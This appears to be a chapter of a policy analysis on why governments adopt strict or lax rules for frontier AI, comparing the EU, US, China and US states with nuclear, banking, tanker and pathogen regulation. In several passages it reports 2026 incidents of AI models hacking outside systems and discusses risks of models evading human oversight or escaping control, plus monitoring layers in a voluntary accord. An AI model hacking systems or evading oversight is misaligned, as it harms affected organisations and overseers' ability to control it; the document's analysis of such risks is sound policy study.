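We would expect a free-riding government to relax when other countries become strict, and to want foreign developers to be strict while asking little of its own. A government racing to lead should relax when its rival is lax, because it fears being overtaken. A government that doesn't believe in the danger should be lax whatever others do.

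| Explanation | If other countries become stricter | If other countries become laxer | What the government wants from foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Relaxes | Stays the same or tightens | Strictness |
| Race to lead | May tighten | Relaxes | Restraint, above all from the rival |
| Disbelief in the danger | Stays lax | Stays lax | Nothing |

If a lead is valuable enough, a racing government faces a prisoner's dilemma and may stay lax even when its rival is strict. It then looks much like a government that doesn't believe in the danger, except that it would gladly sign an agreement it could enforce.

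California has imposed binding rules on its own developers, even though most of the people those rules protect live elsewhere. None of the three explanations predicts that a government would do this.

### Europe's national champions

A national champion is a domestic company that its government favours for economic or strategic reasons. In the autumn of 2023, France had Mistral, a Paris start-up a few months old, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that had just announced a funding round of about $500 million. Both were building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on.

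The EU's institutions were then negotiating the final text of the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, and by October the negotiators were moving towards a tiered plan with the heaviest duties on the most powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy rejected this plan. Reuters reported that the three governments had agreed on a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying models.

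Under this plan, a tool for sorting job applicants would still have had to meet product standards, but almost no binding rule would have covered what happens in the laboratory. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, likewise publicly argued that the Act should stick to product safety. The company's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who campaigned against strict rules for models.

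The timing fits free-riding. On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs, security measures and safety test results to the government. Two days later Britain opened the first international AI safety summit. Less than two weeks after that, when foreign governments appeared to be getting stricter, three of Europe's largest countries tried to loosen regulation.

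The three governments' behaviour makes more sense as industrial policy than as free-riding. A free-rider should have liked the tiered plan. The most powerful models were nearly all American, so Europeans would have gained some safety while the burden would have fallen largely on OpenAI and Google. The governments' own proposal would have spared those companies too. The governments wanted Mistral and Aleph Alpha to grow into companies that the heaviest duties would cover, and they feared that the duties would prevent that growth. This is a kind of race, though to catch up in a market rather than to build superintelligence first.

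They lost most of the argument. The December 2023 agreement imposed some duties on the developers of all general-purpose models. Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ computing operations must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's models at the time were well below that threshold. President Macron complained within days that Europe was regulating faster than its competitors, but France eventually voted for the law.

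The champions later accepted the Act, at least on paper. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were among the companies that committed to signing the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act, according to thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was the one company that refused outright. By then Aleph Alpha had largely given up competing with the biggest models, soon after the German government had protected it as a contender.

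Europe moved to loosen the Act again after the United States changed course. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, the latest date would be August 2028.

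This time Europe relaxed its rules while its main competitor was also lax, as the race explanation predicts. In 2023 it had tried to relax them while the United States was tightening its own. The postponed rules are weak evidence about laboratories because they mainly protect Europeans from products used in Europe. The duties on developers of the most powerful models kept to their original timetable and now come with enforcement powers over foreign companies. This is the closest the EU has come to demanding strictness only from foreigners, since the postponement spares thousands of European businesses while the rules that stay on schedule fall mostly on Americans.

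When American laboratories offered to slow down in September 2026, European governments replied that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). A free-rider would have welcomed the offer, since most of the burden would have fallen on American companies. The governments may have expected any slowdown to apply to European companies too, or they may have wanted the next American models for their own economies.

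### Washington and the race with China

Donald Trump revoked Biden's reporting order soon after taking office in January 2025, as Garekar (2026) recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Neither Europe nor China had changed its rules that month. American policy changed because the president changed, much as it had with the social cost of carbon. Biden was also competing with China, and had restricted exports of advanced chips to it in 2022, but he evidently thought the United States could impose a reporting duty and still compete.

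The new administration also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. In December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. The order described the country as in a race with its adversaries.

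Free-riding explains this poorly. If the federal government had wanted safety at someone else's expense, it could have left regulation to California and let the industry blame the state's governor. But the companies that comply with California's law are American, so it probably counted their costs as a cost to the country.

The US government has been strict when it saw a direct threat to national security. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law because the United States had no AI-specific safety statute. The harm-share model fits this case well. Hackers with access to the models could have attacked American companies and agencies, so much of the expected harm was domestic. The fault was also in the product, so the government could find it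 by testing.

The government relied on companies' consent for everything else. Another order in June let companies decide whether to submit new models for federal review. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary review framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

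### The laboratories ask to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents capable of taking over the internet. He asked the leading companies to stop competing for technical supremacy and slow down together. He committed Anthropic to outside evaluators with access inside the company, and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment. The heads of Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft expressed support. In July, 1,134 AI laboratory employees had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development.

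Altman's reply is a small piece of evidence that one developer's caution can encourage caution in others. He promised to do the same as Anthropic, whereas a free-riding rival would have praised Anthropic's decision and kept evaluators out of its own company. Still, promising access is easier than granting it. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to coordinate their standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China.

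Trump refused the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also called the warnings a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he thought the warnings were exaggerated. He conceded that guardrails were possible.

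Trump's reply combines the race explanation with disbelief, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. If he thinks the danger is a hoax, he should see no benefit in strictness and refuse even a small sacrifice for it, almost regardless of what China does. If he thinks the danger is real but a lead is worth more, his argument depends entirely on China. One way to tell is to look at what he sought from Beijing. If he believed in the danger and feared losing the race, he should have pressed hard for a joint slowdown that he could verify, because racing countries gain more from an agreement than free-riders do. Trump and President Xi discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. This suggests some belief in the danger, but not much urgency.

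David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of the administration's AI policy, gave a different reason for refusing. He accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hobble newer rivals. If the unreleased models were so frightening, he wrote, the companies should slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that the companies faced massive product-liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

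Sacks was in effect predicting that self-interest would make companies careful enough. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent an attack that a court could trace to its product, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over, because it cannot pay for more harm than it is worth. His point about permission also leaves out antitrust law. A company may slow down on its own, but competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking that law, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver.

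### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also check the controls, and an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly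 to set standards.

These are process standards, and they cover training as well as products. If all six companies followed them, the Accord would do more about the accidents of 2026 than most existing AI laws. But it creates no legal requirement and no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, and Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

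The Accord fits the earlier conclusion that national self-interest is enough to produce precautions that demand little of developers. Monitoring and audits take money and staff, but a company can do both while training its next model at full speed. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the Accord can issue such warnings, but nobody outside the company can punish executives for ignoring them.

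Pure disbelief does not explain these requests either, because a government convinced that the danger was a hoax would have had little reason to ask for any of this. Trump may have wanted to calm the public before the midterm elections in November. Garekar reports that Congress was under growing pressure to act as voters soured on AI and data centres.

### China

China's binding AI rules mostly concern what the public sees. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, companies that offer such services to the public are responsible for the content, and influential services must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, such as a laboratory using its own models internally. Another rule has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

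These priorities closely follow the share of harm that falls at home. Political content that the Communist Party dislikes harms the Party only at home, so the Party bears all the harm from being lax about it. A model that broke into foreign computers during a test would mostly harm other countries.

More recent policy addresses work inside the laboratory. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document from September 2026, explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI, and that officials have announced plans for legislation covering AI's full life cycle. Such a law, which is still only planned, could cover development and internal use.

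Chinese companies have also started to publish more about safety. An analysis cited by Thorbecke found that only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. Since then Tencent has issued an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including independent evaluations of the most serious risks, which no other major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its files in stages.

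If China were free-riding on American caution, we would not expect these changes to come just as American laboratories were promising more of it. A simple race doesn't explain them well either, since Washington had refused to slow down. Thorbecke suggests a selfish motive, that a party obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines act unchecked. This motive fits the forecast that everyone will demand care because everyone is exposed. But a company may also publish a safety report to win foreign customers, and a report on a finished model reveals little about how the company used it in-house before release.

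Beijing responded to the September proposals with hostility. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

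Amodei had given them grounds for this reading. In the essay where he called for cooperation with China, he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from the country, and said that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. His plan would have preserved the American lead. In the two-country race, joint strictness gains each side 13.04, so China would lose from the agreement if the American lead set it back by more than that.

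Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute expressed the Chinese objection by asking, if the United States wants help on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Castillo and Chan (2026), who quote her in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, also report that each country wants to prevent the other from controlling a technological chokepoint. China's refusal therefore fits the race explanation best. It provides little evidence about whether Beijing would accept a slowdown on equal terms, because nobody had offered one.

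### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that bind the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. About every three months, the company must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of those risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, and the victims don't have to be Californians.

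New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it in early 2026 to closely follow the wording of California's SB 53, and it treats internal use similarly. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the text of SB 53 and The Paypers' November 2026 guide to New York's law. For a company at the revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

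Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could matter a great deal for internal use, because auditors can look at company records that customers and journalists never see.

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before using a new model internally or sets a minimum testing period. The developer writes its own framework. In their study of internal deployment, Kwon and Casper found that ambiguous definitions and one-off assessments could let internal systems escape the 2025 rules.

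On a narrow reading of the harm-share model, California had little reason to regulate its own developers, because its 39 million or so people are roughly half a percent of the world's population. In the earlier example, where the world would choose ten weeks of testing, a government with that share of the harm would choose about eight hours.

But the law's requirements cost little enough to be justified even if only the benefits to Californians count. Suppose that complying costs all developers together $10 million a year, an invented figure. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk of human extinction by one in a million would prevent 39 expected deaths in California, worth $390 million. The benefits to Californians would therefore cover the cost if the law reduced the risk by only about one in 39 million a year.

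Developers were already doing much of what the laws require. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and say a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn voluntary practices into law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Harmonised process standards in the EU also often grew out of what companies were already doing.

Stricter versions, which could have stopped a powerful model, passed the legislatures in California and New York, but the governors would not accept them. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have limited internal use by forbidding a developer to use a model for anything beyond training and testing it if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the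 governor.

California is still a counterexample, because it hosts most of the leading American laboratories and risked driving some of them away. New York and Illinois risked less because none of the leading developers has its headquarters in either state, so companies elsewhere pay most of the cost of the two states' laws. This resembles a free-rider wanting outsiders to be strict, except that New York and Illinois passed rules instead of waiting for California's to protect them.

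Federal inaction seems to have helped the laws pass. Supporters in all three states could argue that Congress had left a gap, and SB 53 lets California accept compliance with suitable federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. State lawmakers treated federal rules as a substitute for theirs and did more because the federal government did less, which is the opposite of what a race explanation would have predicted.

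There was also a California effect of sorts, this time for a process rule. Once developers had prepared a framework for one state, they wanted the next state to ask for the same document. New York copied California's wording, which made its law cheaper for the industry to comply with. This works best for paperwork, because a developer can send one framework to three states at almost no extra cost. A three-month delay is just as expensive however many states require it.

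### Motives that look alike

When the total risk is the sum of each laboratory's risk, a government that believes in the danger but ignores harm to foreigners may behave just like one that doesn't believe in it. Trump's remarks suggest that he doesn't believe in the danger, but a politician who wanted to avoid the drawbacks of being strict with developers would have good reason to say the same things.

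The role of industry is also hard to isolate. Mistral's interests and France's national interest coincided in 2023, so a government that had given in to lobbying would have looked like one pursuing a strategy. In the United States, the AI companies disagreed with the president in September 2026, so simple capture by them is an unlikely explanation for his refusal. However, Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies that would have slowed down, took his side.

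A clearer test would be a large, visible change in one country's rules while politics elsewhere stayed the same. China's planned law could provide one. If the law put binding limits on internal use and the United States then relaxed its own rules further, free-riding would look more plausible. If the United States adopted matching rules instead, that would suggest that fear of a lax China had been the obstacle.

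Such a test works only if governments know what the others require. The US government has kept the contents of its August framework for reviewing American models private, so a Chinese official who wanted to match American caution, or to rely on it, could not learn from the framework what it requires.

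## Have shared dangers raised standards in other industries?

Nuclear accidents, bank failures, tanker spills and accidents in research on dangerous pathogens have hurt people in other countries. Nuclear plants, banks and tankers now face stricter standards across much of the world than they did in 1970. In pathogen research, each country still largely sets its own rules.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but American operators feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, although no law required it. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees presents the change that followed as a surprising success for self-regulation.

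According to a presentation at CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO's inspection teams include engineers from other companies. The industry helps write the standards, but INPO makes the final decision on them. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session each year in which INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of the plants from best to worst.

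The operators also had a financial reason to care about each other's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they all contribute to the damages if an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance covers. Devanney, an opinionated blogger on nuclear power, argues that this made them each other's insurers. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, because it would be nearly impossible to get insurance for a plant outside it.

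Progress was uneven. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that the federal regulator had left some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. But that criticism applies mainly to the government, so Rees could still be right about the operators.

After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, operators around the world copied the American idea, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. Its members also review each other's plants. They had good reason to fear for their shared reputation. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors within days, although those reactors had not had an accident. But the experts in charge of reactors may see less connection between a foreign accident and their own plants. The American Academy of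 Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that people in other countries often respond to an accident by saying "we don't build our reactors that way".

Governments have been less willing to submit to each other's inspections. Chernobyl also led countries to adopt a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in 1994. According to Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, the treaty commits members to a high level of safety but not to any technical benchmark. Every three years each government reports on its own plants and the others comment, but they cannot make it change anything. In 2010 Japan reported that it had "ensured implementation" of the treaty, but Hibbs thinks that in hindsight it lacked both a properly independent regulator and safe enough sites.

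After Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed compulsory reviews by the International Atomic Energy Agency. China, India and the United States rejected the idea as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Switzerland then proposed safety targets for old reactors as well as new ones. European countries mostly supported this, having already made their operators upgrade old plants. U.S. experts said the targets might force many American reactors to close. Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015) reports that some governments also doubted they could get a revised treaty ratified at home.

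In February 2015 the members settled for a declaration of principles, which Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* describes as a non-binding pledge. According to the IAEA's official record (2015), the declaration has the same objective as the Swiss amendment. Switzerland's top nuclear safety official said the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved".

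The American refusal looks only a little like free-riding. American operators do gain when foreign plants become safer, but American regulators believed that cheaper measures had made the old plants safe enough, and the people who live near those plants are Americans. Soviet citizens suffered most of the harm from Chernobyl, although fallout reached as far as Wales, where some farmers faced limits on selling their sheep until 2012. A country with reactors therefore has a high harm share and strong reasons to be careful even under a weak treaty, while a country with an AI laboratory may have a much lower harm share.

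### Banking

Bank failures spread because banks owe each other money. In June 1974 German regulators closed Herstatt, a small bank that had gambled on currencies. Foreign banks that had paid it German marks that day did not receive the dollars it owed them in New York. A bank's main protection against failure is its capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other banks lose anything. But banks usually find capital more expensive than borrowed money, so a bank with less capital can undercut its rivals.

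Later that year central bankers set up the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from different countries still meet. The committee took more than a decade to agree on a minimum level of capital. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* recounts that in 1984 Paul Volcker, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, suggested a minimum of 5 percent of a bank's assets, but the other central bank governors turned it down.

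By then the danger was obvious. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest American banks had lent 140 percent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which could not repay. When American regulators proposed stricter rules in 1986, the banks complained that their foreign competitors would not have to follow them. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint proposal. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) calls the proposal a response to international banks' growing demands for more similar rules.

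The two countries behaved like players in an assurance game, waiting for others to join before going ahead. Lichtenstein (1988) notes in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* that the American agencies published draft rules but postponed the final decision until more countries joined.

Japan mattered most, because its banks did more than a third of the world's international lending and held little capital. Tamura explains in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (2005) that the Japanese banks disliked the proposal but feared that refusing it would shut them out of New York and London. Their regulator, which had been trying to make them raise capital, welcomed the foreign pressure. In return for joining, Japan won the right for its banks to count 45 percent of their unrealised gains on shares as capital. Central bank governors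 adopted the Basel Accord in 1988, fourteen years after Herstatt but only eighteen months after the joint proposal. It required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Over 100 countries later adopted it.

Scholars disagree about how much of this was due to shared danger. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein 1989) emphasises British and American leadership in response to risks that national rules could no longer control. Oatley thinks governments mainly wanted to protect their own banks from cheaper competitors. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* discusses work by the historian Alexis Drach, who finds that most European countries wanted stronger banks anyway. If Oatley is right, Basel is an example of competition raising a standard, which was possible because the countries that wanted strictness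 controlled markets that everyone else needed.

The Accord was easier to adopt than to keep effective. Japan's concession worked only while share prices were high. Tamura quotes estimates that Japan's large commercial banks had an average capital ratio of 8.4 percent with the Nikkei share index at 24,500, but only 7.4 percent at 18,500. The index peaked near 39,000 in 1989, then fell by about half. Tamura concludes that Japan fell short of the spirit of the rules throughout the 1990s. Banks elsewhere also found ways around the rules. Oatley points out that a loan to a heavily indebted start-up required no more capital than one to a company with the best credit rating, so banks had a reason to prefer the start-up's higher interest.

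After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee wrote tougher rules and agreed on the last of them in 2017. The March 2026 proposals were the second full American attempt to apply the 2017 rules, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). They would ease capital requirements for banks of all sizes to encourage lending (OBA, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*, 2026). They would cut large banks' requirements by about 5 percent, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20 percent (CFi.CN, *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*, 2026). The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules in December 2026.

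Europe has also relaxed its approach. JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026* reports that the European Union has applied most of the new rules since January 2025 but has twice postponed the part on trading risks. GlobalCapital's *Nationalist bank regulation from the US is the rule, not the exception* reports that the Basel Committee had earlier judged the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because it let banks hold less capital against loans to small businesses. The Committee can publish such judgements but can't impose penalties.

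### Oil tankers

A tanker's owner can choose which country to register it in, and that country is responsible for ensuring the ship is safe. Panama, Liberia and the Bahamas earn fees by registering thousands of foreign-owned ships, and a spill from one of them will almost always pollute someone else's coast. These countries' harm share is close to zero, so the harm-share model predicts that they will be lax about safety.

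The pressure for stricter rules came from countries that received the oil. In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez, an American ship, ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes. Seventeen months later Congress passed a law that required new tankers calling at American ports to have a double hull, so that a hole in the outer one would not necessarily let the oil out. Single-hulled tankers had to stop calling there by dates between 1995 and 2015, depending on their age, size and design. These rules applied to foreign ships too.

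The United States was the world's largest oil importer, and a tanker can sail for 25 years or more. An owner ordering a new ship therefore had good reason to choose one that could enter American ports, even if its first customers were in Asia. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a similar requirement for new tankers worldwide. Old ships took longer to replace. After the Erika sank off France in 1999 and the Prestige off Spain in 2002, the European Union closed its ports to single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil. The IMO then brought the worldwide deadline for retiring most single-hulled tankers forward to 2010.

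The tanker case is the clearest example of a few strict countries raising a standard for everyone. But the United States did not have to care about foreigners, because it wanted to protect its own coast from ships that came to its own ports. It could also check compliance easily, since an inspector can see whether a ship has two hulls. Whether the crew gets enough sleep is much harder to find out. (Double hulls also deserve only part of the credit for cleaner seas. Large spills had already fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 9 a year in the 1980s.)

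Restricting port access also does not keep away ships that are only passing by. The Prestige had loaded in Latvia and Russia and was heading for Asia under the Bahamian flag. It had not planned to stop in Spain, so closing Spanish ports would not have kept it away.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s came back and spread around the world. Because it had hardly changed in twenty years, many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nobody has established which one, and no international rule followed.

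Laboratory accidents have led to stricter rules when their source was known. In 1978 a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox and died. Dozens of laboratories had held the virus a few years earlier, but by 1984 only two officially did, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Countries gave up their stocks voluntarily, which was easy because vaccination had wiped out the disease and few scientists still needed the virus. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. China issued national laboratory safety rules later that year.

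The United States also acted after mistakes at home. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control disclosed that some of its workers might have been exposed to live anthrax, and that a few months earlier it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with a deadlier strain. That October the government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially affected 21 projects, though officials later let ten continue. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

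The pause covered only work that the US government paid for. Other major funders did not match it, and laboratories with their own money could carry on legally. Even some American-funded work abroad continued. In 2016 US officials allowed a project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses, because they did not expect the results to be more dangerous. No worldwide register of such experiments exists, so it is hard to tell whether the pause moved any research abroad. Whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident is still disputed.

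Other countries may have been free-riding on American caution, or they may have thought the caution was mistaken. Many virologists in the United States also considered the experiments valuable and the risk low. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in China, Iran and countries without adequate oversight. The order gives foreign laboratories a reason to be careful if they need American grants, but not if their own government pays for everything.

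No treaty sets binding containment standards for these laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons, but it has no inspectors and no rules for how civilian laboratories should contain viruses. The World Health Organization publishes a detailed safety manual, but it is only advice.

### Environmental standards

Four industries could be unusual, so broader data help. In *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, Holzinger and Sommerer tracked 17 environmental limits in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005. Of 918 changes, 865 made the rules stricter. Sixteen of the 53 apparent relaxations resulted only from a change in how laboratories measured car exhaust.

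Process standards also became stricter, though less consistently than product standards. The table groups Holzinger and Sommerer's counts by type.

| Type of limit | Number of changes | Share that made rules stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Product standards, such as car exhaust | 569 | 97% |
| Process standards with EU-wide rules: emissions from large combustion plants | 120 | 99% |
| Process standards without EU-wide rules: factory discharges into water | 133 | 83% |
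| Limits with little effect on trade, such as recycling targets | 96 | 90% |

Most of the looser water limits came from Mexico and eastern Europe. Many eastern European governments had strict limits that they did not enforce, and in the 1990s they replaced them with realistic ones, so even those changes are poor evidence of a race to the bottom.

Holzinger and Sommerer attribute the upward trend mainly to EU harmonisation and international environmental agreements. They suggest that governments and companies sometimes seek a common European rule because they fear being undercut. For process standards alone, they found no clear effect of EU membership, but countries tightened these standards more often if they had joined more international agreements or had a Greenpeace office.

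These results are weaker evidence about harms abroad. The data do not record how much of each country's pollution crossed a border. They also show only whether limits became stricter, and even a government that ignores harm to foreigners will tighten its rules when filters become cheaper. In the harm-share model, cheaper testing leads a country to test more, but the country still falls just as far short of the amount the world would choose.

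Acid rain is a better test, because it came from a process and crossed borders. In the 1970s Sweden and Norway complained that sulphur from British and German power stations was killing the fish in their lakes. West Germany did little until the early 1980s, when Germans began to fear for their own forests. It set strict limits in 1983 and pressed the rest of the European Community to follow. Britain, where the prevailing winds carried much of the sulphur out to sea and towards Scandinavia, resisted for years. The Community agreed on limits in 1988, with an easier target for Britain than for Germany. Standards did rise for a harm felt abroad, but it took more than fifteen years, and the harm at home seems to have moved Germany more than its neighbours' complaints did.

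### Which of these conditions does frontier AI have?

Standards rose fastest when the public could see accidents, when one operator's mistake hurt all the other operators, or when countries with strict standards controlled something everybody needed.

| Industry | Visible accidents | One accident hurts every operator | Few operators | A gate that strict countries control | Time to a new standard |
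|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes, through reputation and, in the US, shared liability | Yes | Not between countries | 9 months for INPO, 8 years for the treaty |
| Banking | Yes | Often, because panic spreads | A few dozen large international banks | Access to New York and London | 14 years |
| Oil tankers | Yes | Only slightly | No | Ports | 17 months for the US law, 3 years for the worldwide rule on new tankers |
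| Pathogen research | Rarely | Only slightly | No | Research grants, for some laboratories | No binding world standard after nearly 50 years |
| Frontier AI | Only if developers disclose them | Unclear | Yes | Markets for products, but not for internal use | 10 weeks for a voluntary accord |

Three Mile Island shows that an accident can change an industry without killing anyone. The hacking incidents of 2026 also prompted a response, the White House Accord, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. But AI accidents can be harder for outsiders to detect than a reactor meltdown or a sunken tanker. The first two companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed its models' attacks, and the public found out only because Anthropic disclosed them. If a developer hid such an accident, it could remain obscure, like the origin of the 1977 flu.

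Frontier AI has few operators, which makes mutual inspection practical, but it lacks most of the other conditions that helped INPO. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, listed what set nuclear power apart: one accident that transformed the industry, little competition between companies, almost identical technology, and no trade secrets. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. The Accord commits them to outside audits and regular meetings, but a company would be much more reluctant to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks in its laboratory.

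It is also unclear whether AI developers share a reputation. If the public came to fear AI in general, a disaster at one developer could lead to restrictions on all of them. A smaller accident might instead send customers to a competitor that says it builds its models differently. This is even more likely between American and Chinese developers, because each side could blame the other's carelessness. Nuclear operators managed to cooperate across the Cold War divide partly because electricity companies in Ohio and Ukraine were not competing with each other.

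Governments could create a common interest among developers by copying the American nuclear liability law. Suppose five developers had to split equally any accident costs above the responsible company's insurance. If the excess was $10 billion, each would owe $2 billion, so each would want to know what the others were doing. But the responsible company would pay only a fifth of the excess, which weakens its reason to be careful. The arrangement therefore works only if developers can inspect one another and raise a company's costs when they find problems, as INPO and the insurers can do with a nuclear plant.

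For countries that cannot rely on the developers' shared interests, control over entry matters most. The tanker rules worked, even with thousands of ships and little shared reputation, because the ships had to come to port. A developer that sells a model abroad similarly has to enter foreign markets, but a model it uses only internally does not. Such a model can still harm other countries, just as the Prestige harmed a country without calling at its ports.

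## Can a large market impose its rules on foreign laboratories?

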